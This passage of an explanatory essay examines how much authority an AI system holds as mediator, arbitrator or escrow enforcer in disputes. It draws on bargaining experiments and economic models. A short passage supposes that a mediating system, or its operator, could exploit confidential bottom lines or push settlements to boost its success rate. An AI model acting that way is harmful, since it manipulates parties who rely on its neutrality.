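# AI as mediator, arbitrator or enforcer: how much authority each role carries

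## Suggesting, ruling and enforcing: three roles for a third party

When two parties cannot settle a dispute, they often bring in a third party. A mediator helps them talk and sometimes proposes terms. An arbitrator makes a decision that the parties have agreed in advance to accept. An escrow agent holds money or goods until a condition is met or someone decides who should get them. Software began to be used for this work in the mid-1990s, when online trade started to cause small disputes between distant strangers who could not practically go to court, and eBay built a partly automated complaints procedure. Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin, early writers on the subject, called the technology a "fourth party" that could either support the human third party or replace it, as Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy recount in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*. Large language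 models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can do more of the third party's job than eBay's forms could, because they can read a case file and write a reasoned proposal or a draft ruling.

### One dispute, three procedures

Suppose a contractor renovates a shop and claims $40,000 for the work. The client says part of it is defective and offers $10,000. Both give their contract, invoices and photographs to an AI system, which returns a figure of $26,000 and two pages of reasons. The figure and the reasons are the same whether the system's role is to suggest, rule or enforce.

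In the first version, the $26,000 is a recommendation that the parties are free to refuse. If both accept it, they sign a settlement, which binds them as an ordinary contract. If either refuses, the dispute remains unresolved and each party is left with its outside option, which is whatever it gets by refusing. That could be more haggling, a lawsuit, or a debt written off.

In the second version, the building contract contains an arbitration clause. Under such a clause, the parties agree beforehand that a third party's decision, called an award, will bind them. (We assume for now that the law lets a machine issue one.) If the client disagrees with the $26,000 award, he can ask a court to set it aside (cancel it), but courts do this only on limited, mostly procedural grounds, which do not normally include a mistake about the quality of the tiling. The contractor still has no money, and if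 the client will not pay, she has to ask a court to collect the $26,000.

In the third version, the client paid $40,000 into escrow before the work began. The system now releases $26,000 to the contractor and returns $14,000 to the client. This is enforcement, which means carrying out an outcome whether or not the losing party still agrees. The client may still think he owed only $10,000, but he is now the one who has to sue to recover money the contractor already has.

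The system in the third version both judges and pays, but the two functions can be split. An escrow agent that releases the money when a human arbitrator tells it to, or when a courier records a delivery, enforces without judging. The names of the roles therefore combine four questions that are better asked separately.

| | The system suggests | The system rules | The system holds the money and pays |
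|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the outcome? | The system | The system | The system |
| Does it bind? | Only once both parties accept | Yes, as an award | Yes, and the payment has already happened |
| Who carries it out? | The parties | The parties, or a court if one of them balks | The system |
| What does refusal cost? | The offer, plus the expense of the outside option | A court challenge on narrow grounds | A lawsuit to get the money back |

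The first row is the same in every column, and the usual labels leave it out. Its identical entries also hide some variety. The machine's draft may go to a person who reviews and signs it before it takes effect. The American Arbitration Association's new service for construction disputes requires this human sign-off. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy note that some tools offer predictions and recommendations to the judge, arbitrator or mediator, in which case the parties may never see them. If the arbitrator in a construction dispute adopts a recommendation, the contractor receives it as a ruling.

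The last row matters more than it seems to, because litigation costs can give a system that only makes recommendations some power over the outcome. Suppose both sides expect a court to award the contractor $30,000, and each would spend $8,000 on getting there. Going to court would leave the contractor with $22,000 and cost the client $38,000, so both would be better off settling for any figure in between. If they treat the recommendation as the last offer before a lawsuit, the system can get both to sign at $23,000 or at $37,000, even though each can still refuse. If litigation were free, the range would shrink to $30,000 and the system would lose this power. The parties can also limit it by continuing to bargain after the proposal.

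### Two kinds of mediation

Human mediators disagreed about how far to go in suggesting outcomes long before anyone automated the work. The standard vocabulary comes from the American law professor Leonard Riskin, whose *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996) offered a "grid" for classifying mediators, partly to help parties choose one. One axis runs from facilitative to evaluative. A facilitative mediator manages the talks and leaves the terms to the parties. An evaluative mediator also assesses the case or proposes terms, but cannot impose them. The other axis runs from a narrow to a broad definition of the problem. In the shop dispute, a narrow mediator would keep to the unpaid invoice, while a broad one might ask whether the contractor could repair the defects and win the client's next job.

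On this grid, the AI's figure of $26,000 is evaluative. A facilitative system would have asked the client which defects trouble him, asked the contractor how soon she needs to be paid, and let them decide the amount.

Some mediators deny that the evaluative half of the grid is mediation. *Mapping Mediation* (1998), Kovach and Love's reply to Riskin, argued that a neutral's evaluation should go by another name, but granted that mixed processes can be useful. *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, a post on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog a quarter of a century after the grid appeared, called the two models misleading and listed Riskin among their critics, but acknowledged that many mediators and trainers still use them. The models are good enough for this section. The dispute over the name matters for AI because a product sold as a "mediator" may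 benefit from the reputation of a process in which the neutral proposes nothing.

### The claim that refusal keeps people in control

The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), written jointly by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, are meant to protect the parties through self-determination, defined as "a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices". These choices cover the process as well as the outcome, including who mediates, how the talks run and whether to stay. The 1994 version, which the mediator Bruce Meyerson compares with the revision, was more direct: "Any party may withdraw from mediation at any time." The Standards do not have the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts them, but they remain in use. The Pennsylvania Bar Association approved them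 for its members in May 2025, according to its page on the Standards.

The claim under test follows from this principle. Its holders would argue roughly that a mediator has no power over the result, because a party can reject any proposal and leave. Any settlement is therefore the parties' own work, and they stay in control whether or not the mediator is human. Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology*, a short guide for mediators, applies the principle to software by having mediators disclose the technology, obtain every party's informed consent, and let anyone who is uncomfortable with it opt out. The distinction seems to matter to the public too. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, reviewing the research on attitudes to AI in legal settings, list control over the outcome (mediation as against arbitration, or a human in the loop) among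 the factors that affect whether people accept AI.

The Model Standards require more than the right to leave. A mediator may not take on another role in the same dispute, such as arbitrator, until she has explained what the change implies and the parties have consented. Under that rule, the system in the first version of the shop dispute could not switch to its role in the second version partway through without that explanation and consent. A mediator also may not charge a fee that depends on whether the case settles or for how much, or undermine a party's self-determination to raise her settlement rate. A company that advertises its AI mediator by the share of cases it settles has much the same temptation. The Standards define self-determination as including free and informed choice, but they also acknowledge that a mediator cannot personally ensure that each party's choice is free and informed.

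The counterclaim is that people tend to follow what a neutral third party suggests, so their right to refuse may give them very little control. Lawyers already assume something similar about human mediators. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 518, issued on 15 October 2025, forbids lawyers who mediate to deceive the parties about each other's bottom lines or anything else, as the dispute-resolution blog Indisputably reported in *ABA Issues Formal Opinion*. A lawyer negotiating for a client may exaggerate to some extent, but a mediator may not. *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, a commentary from the New York State Bar Association, explains that the parties rely more on what a mediator tells them because she is neutral. This argument concerns what parties may reasonably expect and does not measure how often they follow a mediator's suggestions.

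If the contractor accepts $26,000 because the reasons convinced her, she has taken good advice and lost no control. But she may instead accept because a computer or the neutral produced the number, when the same reasons from the client's lawyer would not have convinced her. Only the second case is deference, which means following a recommendation because of who or what made it, beyond what its content would justify. The counterclaim holds only if people defer or have some other reason to sign what they cannot judge. The next section covers experiments on how far people follow suggestions.

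### Mediators that act

Researchers in Cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI might help people and machines work together, use "mediator" in a wider sense than lawyers do, which can mislead readers. The field's founding agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, gives third parties two jobs, one concerning information and the other commitment. The first arises because parties with conflicting interests have reasons to lie. Economists design procedures under which telling the truth is in each party's interest, and the agenda suggests that AI could help devise such procedures and act as "a trustworthy mediator" within them.

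A commitment problem is the inability to make a promise or threat that others believe. The agenda illustrates it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. More talk does not help, because the players already have all the relevant information. If one player could bind herself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other would prefer to cooperate. A commitment device is anything that binds an agent to a promise or threat. It may be soft, such as a penalty for backing out, or hard, such as removing the option altogether. An agent can set up some devices alone, but others, such as legal contracts, need everyone's consent. Dafoe and colleagues list delegating to a trusted third party as one way to commit. They expect "smart contracts" (agreements that a program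 carries out) and trusted hardware to let people hand more elaborate commitments to machines without any central authority.

*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in dilemmas of this kind, includes a precise version of the delegated third party. Its mediator sees how many players have delegated to it, then makes the same move for all of them. The models design the mediators themselves and choose between the designs by approval voting. One possible rule is "cooperate if both players delegate, defect if only one does". Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and when one player defects on a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If both players delegate, each gets 3. If only one does, the mediator defects for her, so she gets at least 1 and the other player gets at most 1. Delegating is therefore never worse than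 playing for oneself, and it is strictly better when the other player also delegates.

Lawyers would not call this mediation, because the mediator in the game acts without proposing anything. It corresponds to the escrow account in the shop dispute. Players can refuse freely until they delegate, but not afterwards, and the whole benefit depends on their being unable to back out.

Later papers also propose commitment devices for AI agents, but they identify risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts as devices that software agents could use or that engineers could rebuild for them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats any course of action that is impossible or significantly costly to abandon as a commitment, and expects AI agents to serve as commitment devices themselves. It also warns that such devices may prevent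 recourse when the stakes are high and make extortion and brinkmanship easier. The third party may also have its own interests. Sun, Crapis and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, list strategic behaviour by the mediator among the weaknesses of existing devices. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites Akbarpour and Li's result that if a rational auctioneer can exploit what bidders reveal, many standard auction designs become unworkable unless something binds the auctioneer too. In the shop dispute, a system that sees both parties' bottom lines, or the system's operator, could similarly exploit that information.

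### The right to decide and the power to decide

The economic model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In its examples, shareholders formally control a board that in practice follows the company's executives, and a president actually makes only a few of the decisions that leave the executive branch.

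The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates and advises. They can choose one of several projects or none. With probability E the principal learns exactly what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent learns the same with probability e. An informed principal picks her favourite and ignores the advice. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, they choose no project. The agent's suggestion therefore determines the choice with probability (1−E)e.

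If the client is the principal and an AI adviser is the agent, with E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, the client decides on his own knowledge in 20% of cases, the adviser's suggestion goes through in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and there is no deal in the remaining 8%. If the adviser instead holds the formal right to decide and both probabilities stay the same, its choice prevails whenever it is informed, which is 90% of the time. Moving from suggesting to ruling therefore changes whose choice prevails in only 18% of cases, those in which both sides are informed (0.2 × 0.9). Aghion and Tirole make the general point that who holds authority over a decision matters only when both parties know its consequences.

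The client has good reason to approve in those 72 cases, given several assumptions. At least one project is bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The agent's favourite, however, is worth on average a fraction α of B to the client, where B is his gain from his own favourite and α is above zero. His expected payoff is EB + (1−E)eαB, less the cost of investigating. In the simplest version, α is the probability that the two have the same favourite. If α is 0.9, most of the projects he approves in the 72% are ones he would have chosen himself. If α is 0.5, in 36% of all cases he approves a project he would have replaced had he known more.

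In the paper, E and e depend on how hard each side chooses to investigate. The principal stops when the marginal cost of learning more equals (1−αe)B. That expression falls as the adviser becomes better informed or better aligned with her, so she has less reason to check when her adviser is good, and an E of 0.2 may partly result from an e of 0.9. Aghion and Tirole's agent also investigates less when he expects the principal to overrule him. An AI system with fixed abilities and no career may not, in which case only the effect on the principal remains.

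Applying the model to a dispute takes some care because it has one decision-maker, whereas a settlement needs two signatures. If contractor and client were each independently informed with probability 0.2, neither could judge the proposal in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 57.6% of cases, so a second party with a veto helps somewhat. Refusal has no cost in the basic model. In a variant, reversing the agent's decision is costly, so the principal does it only when the loss is large enough to justify it, much as a client facing $8,000 in legal fees will let a $5,000 overcharge pass. An informed agent in the model is also never wrong, which is not a safe assumption for a language model.

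However, an ignorant principal can still use her right to refuse if the agent can produce evidence that she can verify. In this case, which Aghion and Tirole describe in a footnote, she withholds approval until he shows that his proposal is not among the harmful ones. A client does the same when he refuses to sign until he has seen how the system priced each defect.

The model does not include deference. The people in it rely on advice only when they have nothing better to go on, and they overrule it whenever they know more. If real people sometimes know better and sign anyway, they do so within the 18% of cases in which both the client and the adviser are informed. A client who always deferred in those cases would follow the adviser 90% of the time, the same rate as if the adviser had the right to rule.

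## How far people follow suggestions they are free to refuse

People who accept a sensible settlement proposal may simply agree with it, so their acceptance is weak evidence of deference. A random proposal removes that explanation. The economists David Dickinson and Lynn Hunnicutt used random proposals in two bargaining experiments, although they were studying how to reduce disputes, not deference. *Does fact-finding promote settlement?* (2005) tested a procedure from American labour disputes in which a neutral person issues a formal, nonbinding recommendation, sometimes before someone else makes a binding decision. *Nonbinding Recommendations* (2010) added rounds in which the final decision-maker ignored the recommendation.

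### Bargaining with a random suggestion

The 2005 experiment paid 104 university students to bargain over a number, x. Software matched each "buyer" with an anonymous "seller" and kept the pair together for 20 rounds of three minutes. Each round was worth $2.00. At x = 500 both students earned $1.00, and every point above that moved half a cent from the buyer to the seller, so x = 560 gave the seller $1.30 and the buyer $0.70. The students saw only their own payoffs and did not know that 500 was the equal split. They could send each other numbers but no words, and either could accept the other's latest offer at any time.

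Each pair played five rounds under each of four rules:

- **No arbitration.** A pair that reached no deal earned nothing.
- **Arbitration.** If there was no deal, the computer drew x from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 60, and imposed it at no charge.
- **Arbitration after a suggestion with 20% weight.** Halfway through the round, the computer interrupted and suggested a value of x, drawn from the same distribution. If the pair still had no deal at the end, the ruling gave 20% weight to the suggestion and 80% to a fresh draw.
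- **Arbitration after a suggestion with 80% weight.** The procedure was the same with the weights reversed.

The students knew the weights and had seen 100 sample draws, a graph of the distribution and its summary statistics, so they could easily have learned that rulings would centre on 500.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the students were informed and their adviser was not. A payoff table showed each student exactly what any deal was worth to them, and the suggestion was a random number. The only relevant thing they could not know was what the arbitrator would do if they refused. The experiment therefore shows whether people who fully understand a deal still move towards an arbitrary figure, but not how a client behaves when he has no idea whether the tiling is defective.

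### Why a suggestion could cause more disputes

A suggestion may help people agree because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that when bargainers could settle on many different outcomes, they tend to choose a conspicuous one, which he called a focal point. Each accepts it partly because she expects the other to. On this view, the suggestion works even if nobody thinks it is fair.

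It may also do harm by making the ruling easier to predict. People who dislike risk will give something up to avoid a gamble, and the range of deals that both parties prefer to arbitration (economists call it the contract zone) depends on how much of a gamble arbitration is. Henry Farber and Harry Katz made this point in a 1979 model, which Dickinson and Hunnicutt extended by writing the ruling as

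y = γR + (1−γ)D

where y is the imposed value of x, R is the suggestion, D is the arbitrator's own view, and γ is the weight on the suggestion, between 0 and 1. Once the parties have seen R, only the second term is uncertain.

Suppose the computer suggests 560. If the suggestion gets 20% weight, the expected ruling is 0.2 × 560 + 0.8 × 500 = 512, and its standard deviation falls from 60 to 48. If it gets 80% weight, the expected ruling is 548 and the standard deviation is 12.

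If each party would give up 10 points, or five cents, to avoid the original gamble, then without a suggestion the buyer would accept anything up to 510 and the seller anything down to 490, a range of 20 points. In the model, the amount each would give up is proportional to the variance of the ruling, so a suggestion with weight γ multiplies it by (1−γ)². With 20% weight, it falls to 6.4 points each, and the range narrows to 12.8 points. With 80% weight, it falls to 0.4 points each, and the range is worth less than half a cent. Economists disagree about whether a narrower range makes settlement harder, since it also leaves less to argue over. Dickinson and Hunnicutt side with those who expect more disputes.

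The example also shows how little the right to refuse can be worth. If the suggestion has 80% weight, a buyer who rejects 560 can expect a ruling of 548, so refusing gains him 12 points, or six cents. With 20% weight, it would gain him 24 cents. He is formally free to refuse in both cases, but with 80% weight the ruling stays close to the suggestion anyway.

So far the example assumes that both parties predict the ruling correctly. In related work with the same set-up, Dickinson asked bargainers what ruling they expected. Buyers on average expected 484 and sellers 516, each erring in their own favour, although they had seen the distribution. If the buyer and seller held those beliefs and were still willing to give up 10 points, the buyer would go no higher than 494 and the seller no lower than 506, so no deal would be better than arbitration in both parties' eyes.

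The 2010 paper uses this optimism to explain how a suggestion can help. Both parties treat the suggestion as evidence of what an arbitrator thinks is fair, and the party whose estimate is further from it adjusts more. Suppose the suggestion is 560 and each party moves halfway towards it. The buyer now expects 522 and the seller 538, and any deal between 528 and 532 suits them both. If the arbitrator ignores suggestions, the average ruling is still 500. The buyer has then agreed to pay about 15 cents more than he could have expected to pay by refusing, because he treated a random number as evidence of the arbitrator's view.

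### What happened to dispute rates

In Dickinson and Hunnicutt's 2005 experiment, students settled most often when disagreement would cost them the whole $2.00. Free arbitration raised the probability of a dispute by about 27 percentage points, and the two suggestion rules raised it by less. Pairs failed to settle in 75 of 258 rounds (29%) when the suggestion had 20% weight and in 86 of 260 (33%) when it had 80%. They conclude that the suggestion's effect as a focal point outweighed the loss of uncertainty. Disputes were more common at the higher weight, as the uncertainty argument predicts, but chance could easily have produced the difference (p = 0.33).

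Students reached many of the settlements before seeing any suggestion, 106 under the 20% rule and 115 under the 80% rule. Pairs then settled 77 of the 152 remaining rounds under the 20% rule and 59 of 145 under the 80% rule. Agreements also bunched just before the suggestion was due, as they did just before the end of the round. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra deadline at the halfway point rather than the suggestion itself. A rule with a pause but no suggestion would have separated the two effects.

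In the 2010 experiment, 77 pairs each played under four of eight rules. Most of the rules used a more realistic arbitrator, who gave more weight to the midpoint of the parties' final offers when those offers were closer together. For example, if the buyer's last offer was 440 and the seller's was 560, the gap was a fifth of the full 600-point range, so the midpoint of 500 determined 80% of the ruling and the usual formula determined the rest.

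| If the pair did not agree | Suggestion | Rounds ending in dispute | Estimated increase over no arbitration, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both earned nothing | None | 11% | (baseline) |
| Both earned nothing | Yes | 11% | Not significant |
| Random ruling | None | 40% | 46 points |
| Ruling that considered final offers | None | 50% | 50 points |
| Ruling that considered final offers | Yes, ignored | 36% | 41 points |
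| Ruling that considered final offers | Yes, 20% weight | 42% | 42 points |
| Ruling that considered final offers | Yes, 50% weight | 43% | 50 points |
| Ruling that considered final offers | Yes, 80% weight | 37% | 35 points |

The arbitrator followed the same rule in the fourth and fifth rows, and the only difference was a suggestion that played no part in the rule. Disputes fell from 50% to 36%. Controlling for the round number and for how often the pair had already failed to agree, as in the last column, reduces the difference to 9 percentage points (p = 0.06), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

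That result is suggestive but fragile. The 50% figure comes from 100 rounds, and the random ruling without a suggestion produced only 40%, which is much closer to 36%. Not every suggestion helped, either. With 50% weight, the controlled estimate is the same as with no suggestion. Dickinson and Hunnicutt say their model does not explain this. They guess that two equally weighted draws tend to average out, so arbitration is least frightening under that rule and cautious students have less reason to settle early.

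### How far the settlements moved

A suggestion can prevent a dispute without much effect on who gets what, so the settlement amounts need to be examined separately. In their 2005 paper, Dickinson and Hunnicutt counted how many of the settlements reached after students had seen a suggestion were within 60 points of it. The counts were 53 of 77 with 20% weight and 38 of 59 with 80%, or roughly two-thirds in each case. These counts do not show that the suggestions influenced the amounts, because the suggestion was within 60 points of 500, the middle of the range, in 53 and 38 of those rounds. The counts would therefore have been the same if every pair had settled at exactly 500. Dickinson and Hunnicutt acknowledge that the middle of the range may have attracted the bargainers by itself.

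They therefore looked at extreme suggestions, those at least 60 points from 500. When the suggestion had 80% weight in the ruling, 11 of 21 settlements were less than 60 points from it, compared with 9 of 24 when it had 20% weight. They interpreted this as evidence that the suggestion pulled settlements towards it even when it had little influence on the ruling.

Comparing the students with good forecasters weakens that reading. When the suggestion had 80% weight, the expected ruling was so close to it that pairs who settled on that ruling would almost always have been within 60 points of the suggestion. Only about half were, so the students followed these suggestions less than a forecast of the ruling would have justified. With 20% weight, pairs who settled on the expected ruling would have been within 60 points only if the suggestion was less than 75 points from 500. About a third of extreme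 draws meet that condition, so 8 of the 24 settlements would have been within 60 points, and 9 were. The sample is small, but there is no sign that people followed extreme suggestions further than was in their interest.

The 2010 paper's statistical model implies that raising the suggestion from 440 to 560 raised the settlement by about 32 points, or 16 cents, when arbitration would follow. That is about 27% of the change in the suggestion, close to the arbitrator's average weight on the suggestion, which was about 29% across the rounds played under the four suggestion rules with arbitration. People moved about as far as the arbitrator would on average have moved them, which gives no reason to think that they deferred to the computer. The comparison is rough, since some of those rounds ended before the suggestion appeared and others ended in a ruling. The estimate also pools all four rules,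 so it does not establish how far the amounts moved when the arbitrator ignored the suggestion.

When no arbitration would follow, the same change in the suggestion moved the settlement by only about 11 points, or five cents. Here pairs could not use the suggestion to predict what they would get if they failed to agree, since they were certain to earn nothing.

Averages may also hide differences between people. In Dickinson and Hunnicutt's 2005 study, all-male pairs disputed about as often with a heavily weighted suggestion as with none. With that suggestion, pairs with one woman were 14 percentage points less likely to dispute than all-male pairs, and pairs of two women were 24 points less likely. The students did not know each other's sex. Dickinson and Hunnicutt had no prior hypothesis about this difference, so it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

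### Forecasts, anchors and focal points

Dickinson and Hunnicutt consider two explanations for why people might respond to a suggestion that the arbitrator ignores. One is the correction of optimism described above. The other is anchoring, in which people's judgements tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The researchers argue that if anchoring were responsible, suggestions should also have reduced disputes when failing to agree meant earning nothing, but the dispute rate was 11% with and without a suggestion.

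This argument has some force, but 11% leaves little room for improvement. The final bargaining positions also show a less clear pattern than the dispute rates. Without arbitration, sellers' positions hardly moved with the suggestion, but buyers' positions did, and the model shows no significant difference between buyers' responses with and without arbitration. Dickinson and Hunnicutt accept that the buyers' behaviour is consistent with anchoring. This is probably the closest either experiment comes to showing people following a number that should not have mattered to them.

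The optimism explanation also has a problem. The students already knew the distribution, and the suggestion was just another draw from it, so anyone who understood the graph would have learned nothing new. If the suggestion changed their beliefs about an arbitrator who would ignore it, they were either correcting a mistake or making a new one. Usually it would have been a correction, because most suggestions were close to 500, but the buyer who sees 560 and pays 530 has been misled. Neither experiment recorded the students' expectations before and after the suggestion, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

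A focal point can influence a settlement without anyone making an error. In the shop dispute from the previous section, the contractor might think $26,000 too low and the client might think it too high, yet both might sign because each expects the other to accept only that figure. Neither has deferred to the system, but whoever chose the $26,000 has still determined how they divide the money, and a system that had proposed $29,000 might have obtained signatures as easily. Freedom to refuse therefore may not keep people in control, even if nobody trusts the machine. In this experiment, a suggestion with no arbitrator behind it had a modest effect, shifting a few cents of a $2.00 sum.

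A suggestion can also affect the ruling through the parties, even when the arbitrator's formula gives it no weight. In most of the 2010 rounds, the arbitrator gave weight to the midpoint of the final offers, so if a suggestion of 560 leads both sides to raise their offers, it raises the ruling.

### When refusal is expensive

People may also accept a proposal because they cannot afford to continue. In the 2010 study, pairs failed to agree in 11% of rounds when failure cost them everything and in 36% to 50% when they could go to an arbitrator who considered their offers and charged nothing. Dickinson and Hunnicutt point out that the gap is partly due to arbitration being free, but it is still much larger than any effect they attribute to suggestions.

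Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) found the same pattern when they compared several arbitration systems in the laboratory, keeping the distribution of the arbitrator's "fair" awards the same. Disputes were less frequent when they were more expensive and when their outcomes were more uncertain. Uncertainty deters people who dislike risk, so a party may accept a mediocre offer to avoid the chance of a worse outcome.

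A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that people trust the proposer. In the shop dispute, legal costs made any last offer between $22,000 and $38,000 better for both sides than going to court. If a system picked figures at random within that range, both sides could accept every one of them without trusting its judgement.

### Mediators who may later rule

The laboratory experiments kept the suggestion anonymous and impersonal. In a real mediation, the person who makes the suggestion is in the room and may have other powers. McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, ran a field experiment at a community mediation centre, where they randomly assigned disputants and third parties to one of three procedures. The first was ordinary mediation. In the second, the mediator arbitrated if mediation failed, and in the third, someone else did.

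Later writers on mediation cite the experiment as evidence that mediators who can go on to impose a decision intervene more forcefully while still mediating and press the parties harder to agree. There is also some evidence that the parties are more conciliatory towards each other when arbitration will follow. A third party's power to impose a decision can therefore affect the mediation stage, when everyone is still formally free to refuse. This is a good reason for the limits the Model Standards place on mediators who switch to arbitrating the same dispute.

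The design is useful because it separates two threats. If the mediator cannot rule but a stranger would arbitrate after a refusal, a contractor knows that refusing the mediator's suggestion means having an outcome imposed on her. If the mediator would also be the arbitrator, she has further reasons to give way, because his suggestion is a good forecast of his ruling and she may not want to annoy him. Comparing behaviour under the two procedures would measure the effect of combining the roles separately from the effect of arbitration itself. It would not isolate deference to the mediator's judgment, because a contractor would have the same reasons to accept a figure she thought was nonsense.

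### What acceptance rates in real schemes can show

Courts and public bodies have used non-binding rulings for decades. A New York law from the 1960s provides for formal fact-finding in disputes between public employers and their workers. If the fact-finder's recommendation does not produce a settlement, it goes to the legislative body that makes the final decision. Dickinson and Hunnicutt's 2005 paper describes differing opinions of this process. Jean McKelvey predicted in 1969 that legislative bodies would come to ignore the recommendations, and M. D. Karper found in 1994 that this had happened in at least some parts of government. Robert Hebdon nevertheless reported in 2001 that fact-finding had generally succeeded through the 1990s, and he described a 1991 policy change meant to give the recommendations more weight.

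These writers were arguing about γ, in the notation of the experiments. A union has little to gain by rejecting a recommendation that it expects the legislature to adopt, but it loses much less by rejecting one that it expects the legislature to discard. Acceptance rates could therefore differ greatly for the same document with the same formal status, and the difference would not show whether the union respected the fact-finder.

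Differences in settlement rates between procedures also partly reflect selection, because parties often send their easier disputes to mediation and their hardest to arbitration. In *Alternative dispute resolution*, a later overview for IZA World of Labor, Dickinson gives this as a reason to take laboratory evidence seriously, while accepting that such experiments are less realistic and that the subject needs more field experiments. Appeal rates are similarly hard to interpret. A party who does not appeal against a non-binding ruling may agree with it, may have run out of money, or may have learned from a lawyer that the court would probably rule the same way.

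The overview also recommends that mediators offer an explicit settlement figure, which the parties know the arbitrator will see. This may well produce more settlements, but it makes refusal less valuable because the arbitrator can still impose the figure on a party who rejects it. An AI system whose proposals go to the arbitrator as well as the parties would have more authority than the label "mediator" suggests.

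### Designs that could identify deference

To find out why people accept a proposal, an experimenter has to change one reason at a time. The simplest to change is the cost of refusal. If 80% of people accept a proposal when the alternative is a lawsuit that costs $8,000, but only 30% accept the same proposal when the lawsuit is free, then the cost of the lawsuit accounts for most of the acceptance in the first case.

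It is harder to stop people from using the suggestion as a forecast of the ruling. They may still treat it as a clue even if the arbitrator ignores it, as the 2010 experiment shows. The experimenter could pay each party for accurately predicting the ruling, both before and after seeing the suggestion. A party who still predicts a ruling of 500, but now agrees to pay 530, is not relying on the suggestion as a forecast.

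A suggested price can act as a focal point only if both parties know it. An experimenter could rule out this effect by showing the suggestion to the buyer alone and telling him that the seller has not seen it. If the buyer still moves towards the suggested price, the reason cannot be that he expects the seller to meet him there. He may be anchoring on it, or he may trust its source.

Separating deference to a source from other reasons for accepting a suggestion requires varying the source. Dickinson and Hunnicutt's suggestions always came from a computer, and the students knew that they were random, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have given more weight to the same number from a respected judge. A test would give every party the same figure with the same reasons, but tell some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Neither source should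 have a stake in the result, and both should have the same known record of accuracy. Using the other side's lawyer as a source would be less informative, because a lawyer has an obvious motive to mislead and it is sensible to discount what he proposes. If more people then accept the figure from one source than from the other, the extra acceptances are deference to that source.

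## When a recommendation works as well as a ruling

In Dickinson and Hunnicutt's experiments, both bargainers saw the same suggestion, which contained no information about either of them. But mediators often meet each side alone, promise confidentiality, and then make a proposal that draws on what both have said. Each party has to work out what the proposal implies about the other, and the mediator can choose a proposal that reveals more or less. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) used a model to prove that, under certain assumptions, a mediator with this control over information prevents exactly as many conflicts as an arbitrator whose rulings bind both parties, even though either party may refuse the mediator's proposals.

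They wrote about wars, where no court can enforce a ruling against a sovereign state, but they note that economists have also used private information to explain costly trials and strikes. In the shop dispute, the conflict would be a lawsuit, and a strong party would be one whose expert has privately told it that the evidence about the tiling supports its case.

### Two parties who know only their own strength

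Suppose two parties have to divide a pie worth 100. Each is either strong or weak, with equal probability, and knows its own strength but not the other's. If they fail to agree, they fight, which shrinks the pie to 70. Two parties of equal strength then get 35 each on average, while a strong party fighting a weak one gets all 70. Both care only about their average payoff, so a coin toss between 40 and 60 is as good to them as a certain 50.

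A weak party never gets more than 35 from fighting, so it accepts an equal split of 50. A strong party that knows nothing about its opponent expects (70 + 35)/2 = 52.5 from fighting, so it turns down 50. If an equal split were the only offer, the three in four pairs that include a strong party would fight, even though fighting always destroys 30 points they could have shared. Asking the parties how strong they are does not solve the problem by itself, because a weak party wants its opponent to think it is strong.

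### Why the third party must sometimes walk away

The arbitrator in the model first asks each party whether it wants to take part. Each one that does tells her privately whether it is strong or weak. She then either imposes a division or withdraws, and if she withdraws, they fight. To minimize conflict, she gives two weak parties 50 each, and gives a strong party facing a weak one 62.5 and the weak one 37.5. When both parties say they are strong, she gives them 50 each half the time and withdraws the other half. One pair in four consists of two strong parties, so the probability of conflict is 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

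The threat of withdrawal keeps weak parties honest, although two strong parties would both prefer 50 to the 35 they get from fighting. A weak party that tells the truth gets 50 from a weak opponent and 37.5 from a strong one, or 43.75 on average. If it claims to be strong, it gets 62.5 from a weak opponent. Against a strong opponent, it gets 50 half the time and nothing the other half, when the arbitrator withdraws and the weak party loses the fight. That also averages 43.75, so lying gains it nothing. If the arbitrator never withdrew, lying would average 56.25, so every weak party would lie and the reports would be useless.

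A strong party will agree to arbitration only if it averages at least 62.5 against weak opponents. Combined with its average of 42.5 against strong ones, that gives it 52.5 overall, the same as it would get by refusing and fighting. The arbitrator in this model therefore has less power than the word "arbitrator" suggests. Her rulings bind only parties that have agreed to take part, and she has to make taking part worthwhile before they know what she will decide.

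### How the mediator gets the same result

A mediator cannot use the arbitrator's rule. Under that rule, a strong party gets 62.5 only when its opponent is weak. If a mediator proposed 62.5, the strong party would realise that its opponent was weak and would fight for 70.

She could offer the strong party 70, which it would accept. But a weak party would then have more reason to pose as strong, and to deter this she would have to withdraw from 80% of the cases in which both say they are strong. Those are 25% of all cases, so conflict would rise to 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%.

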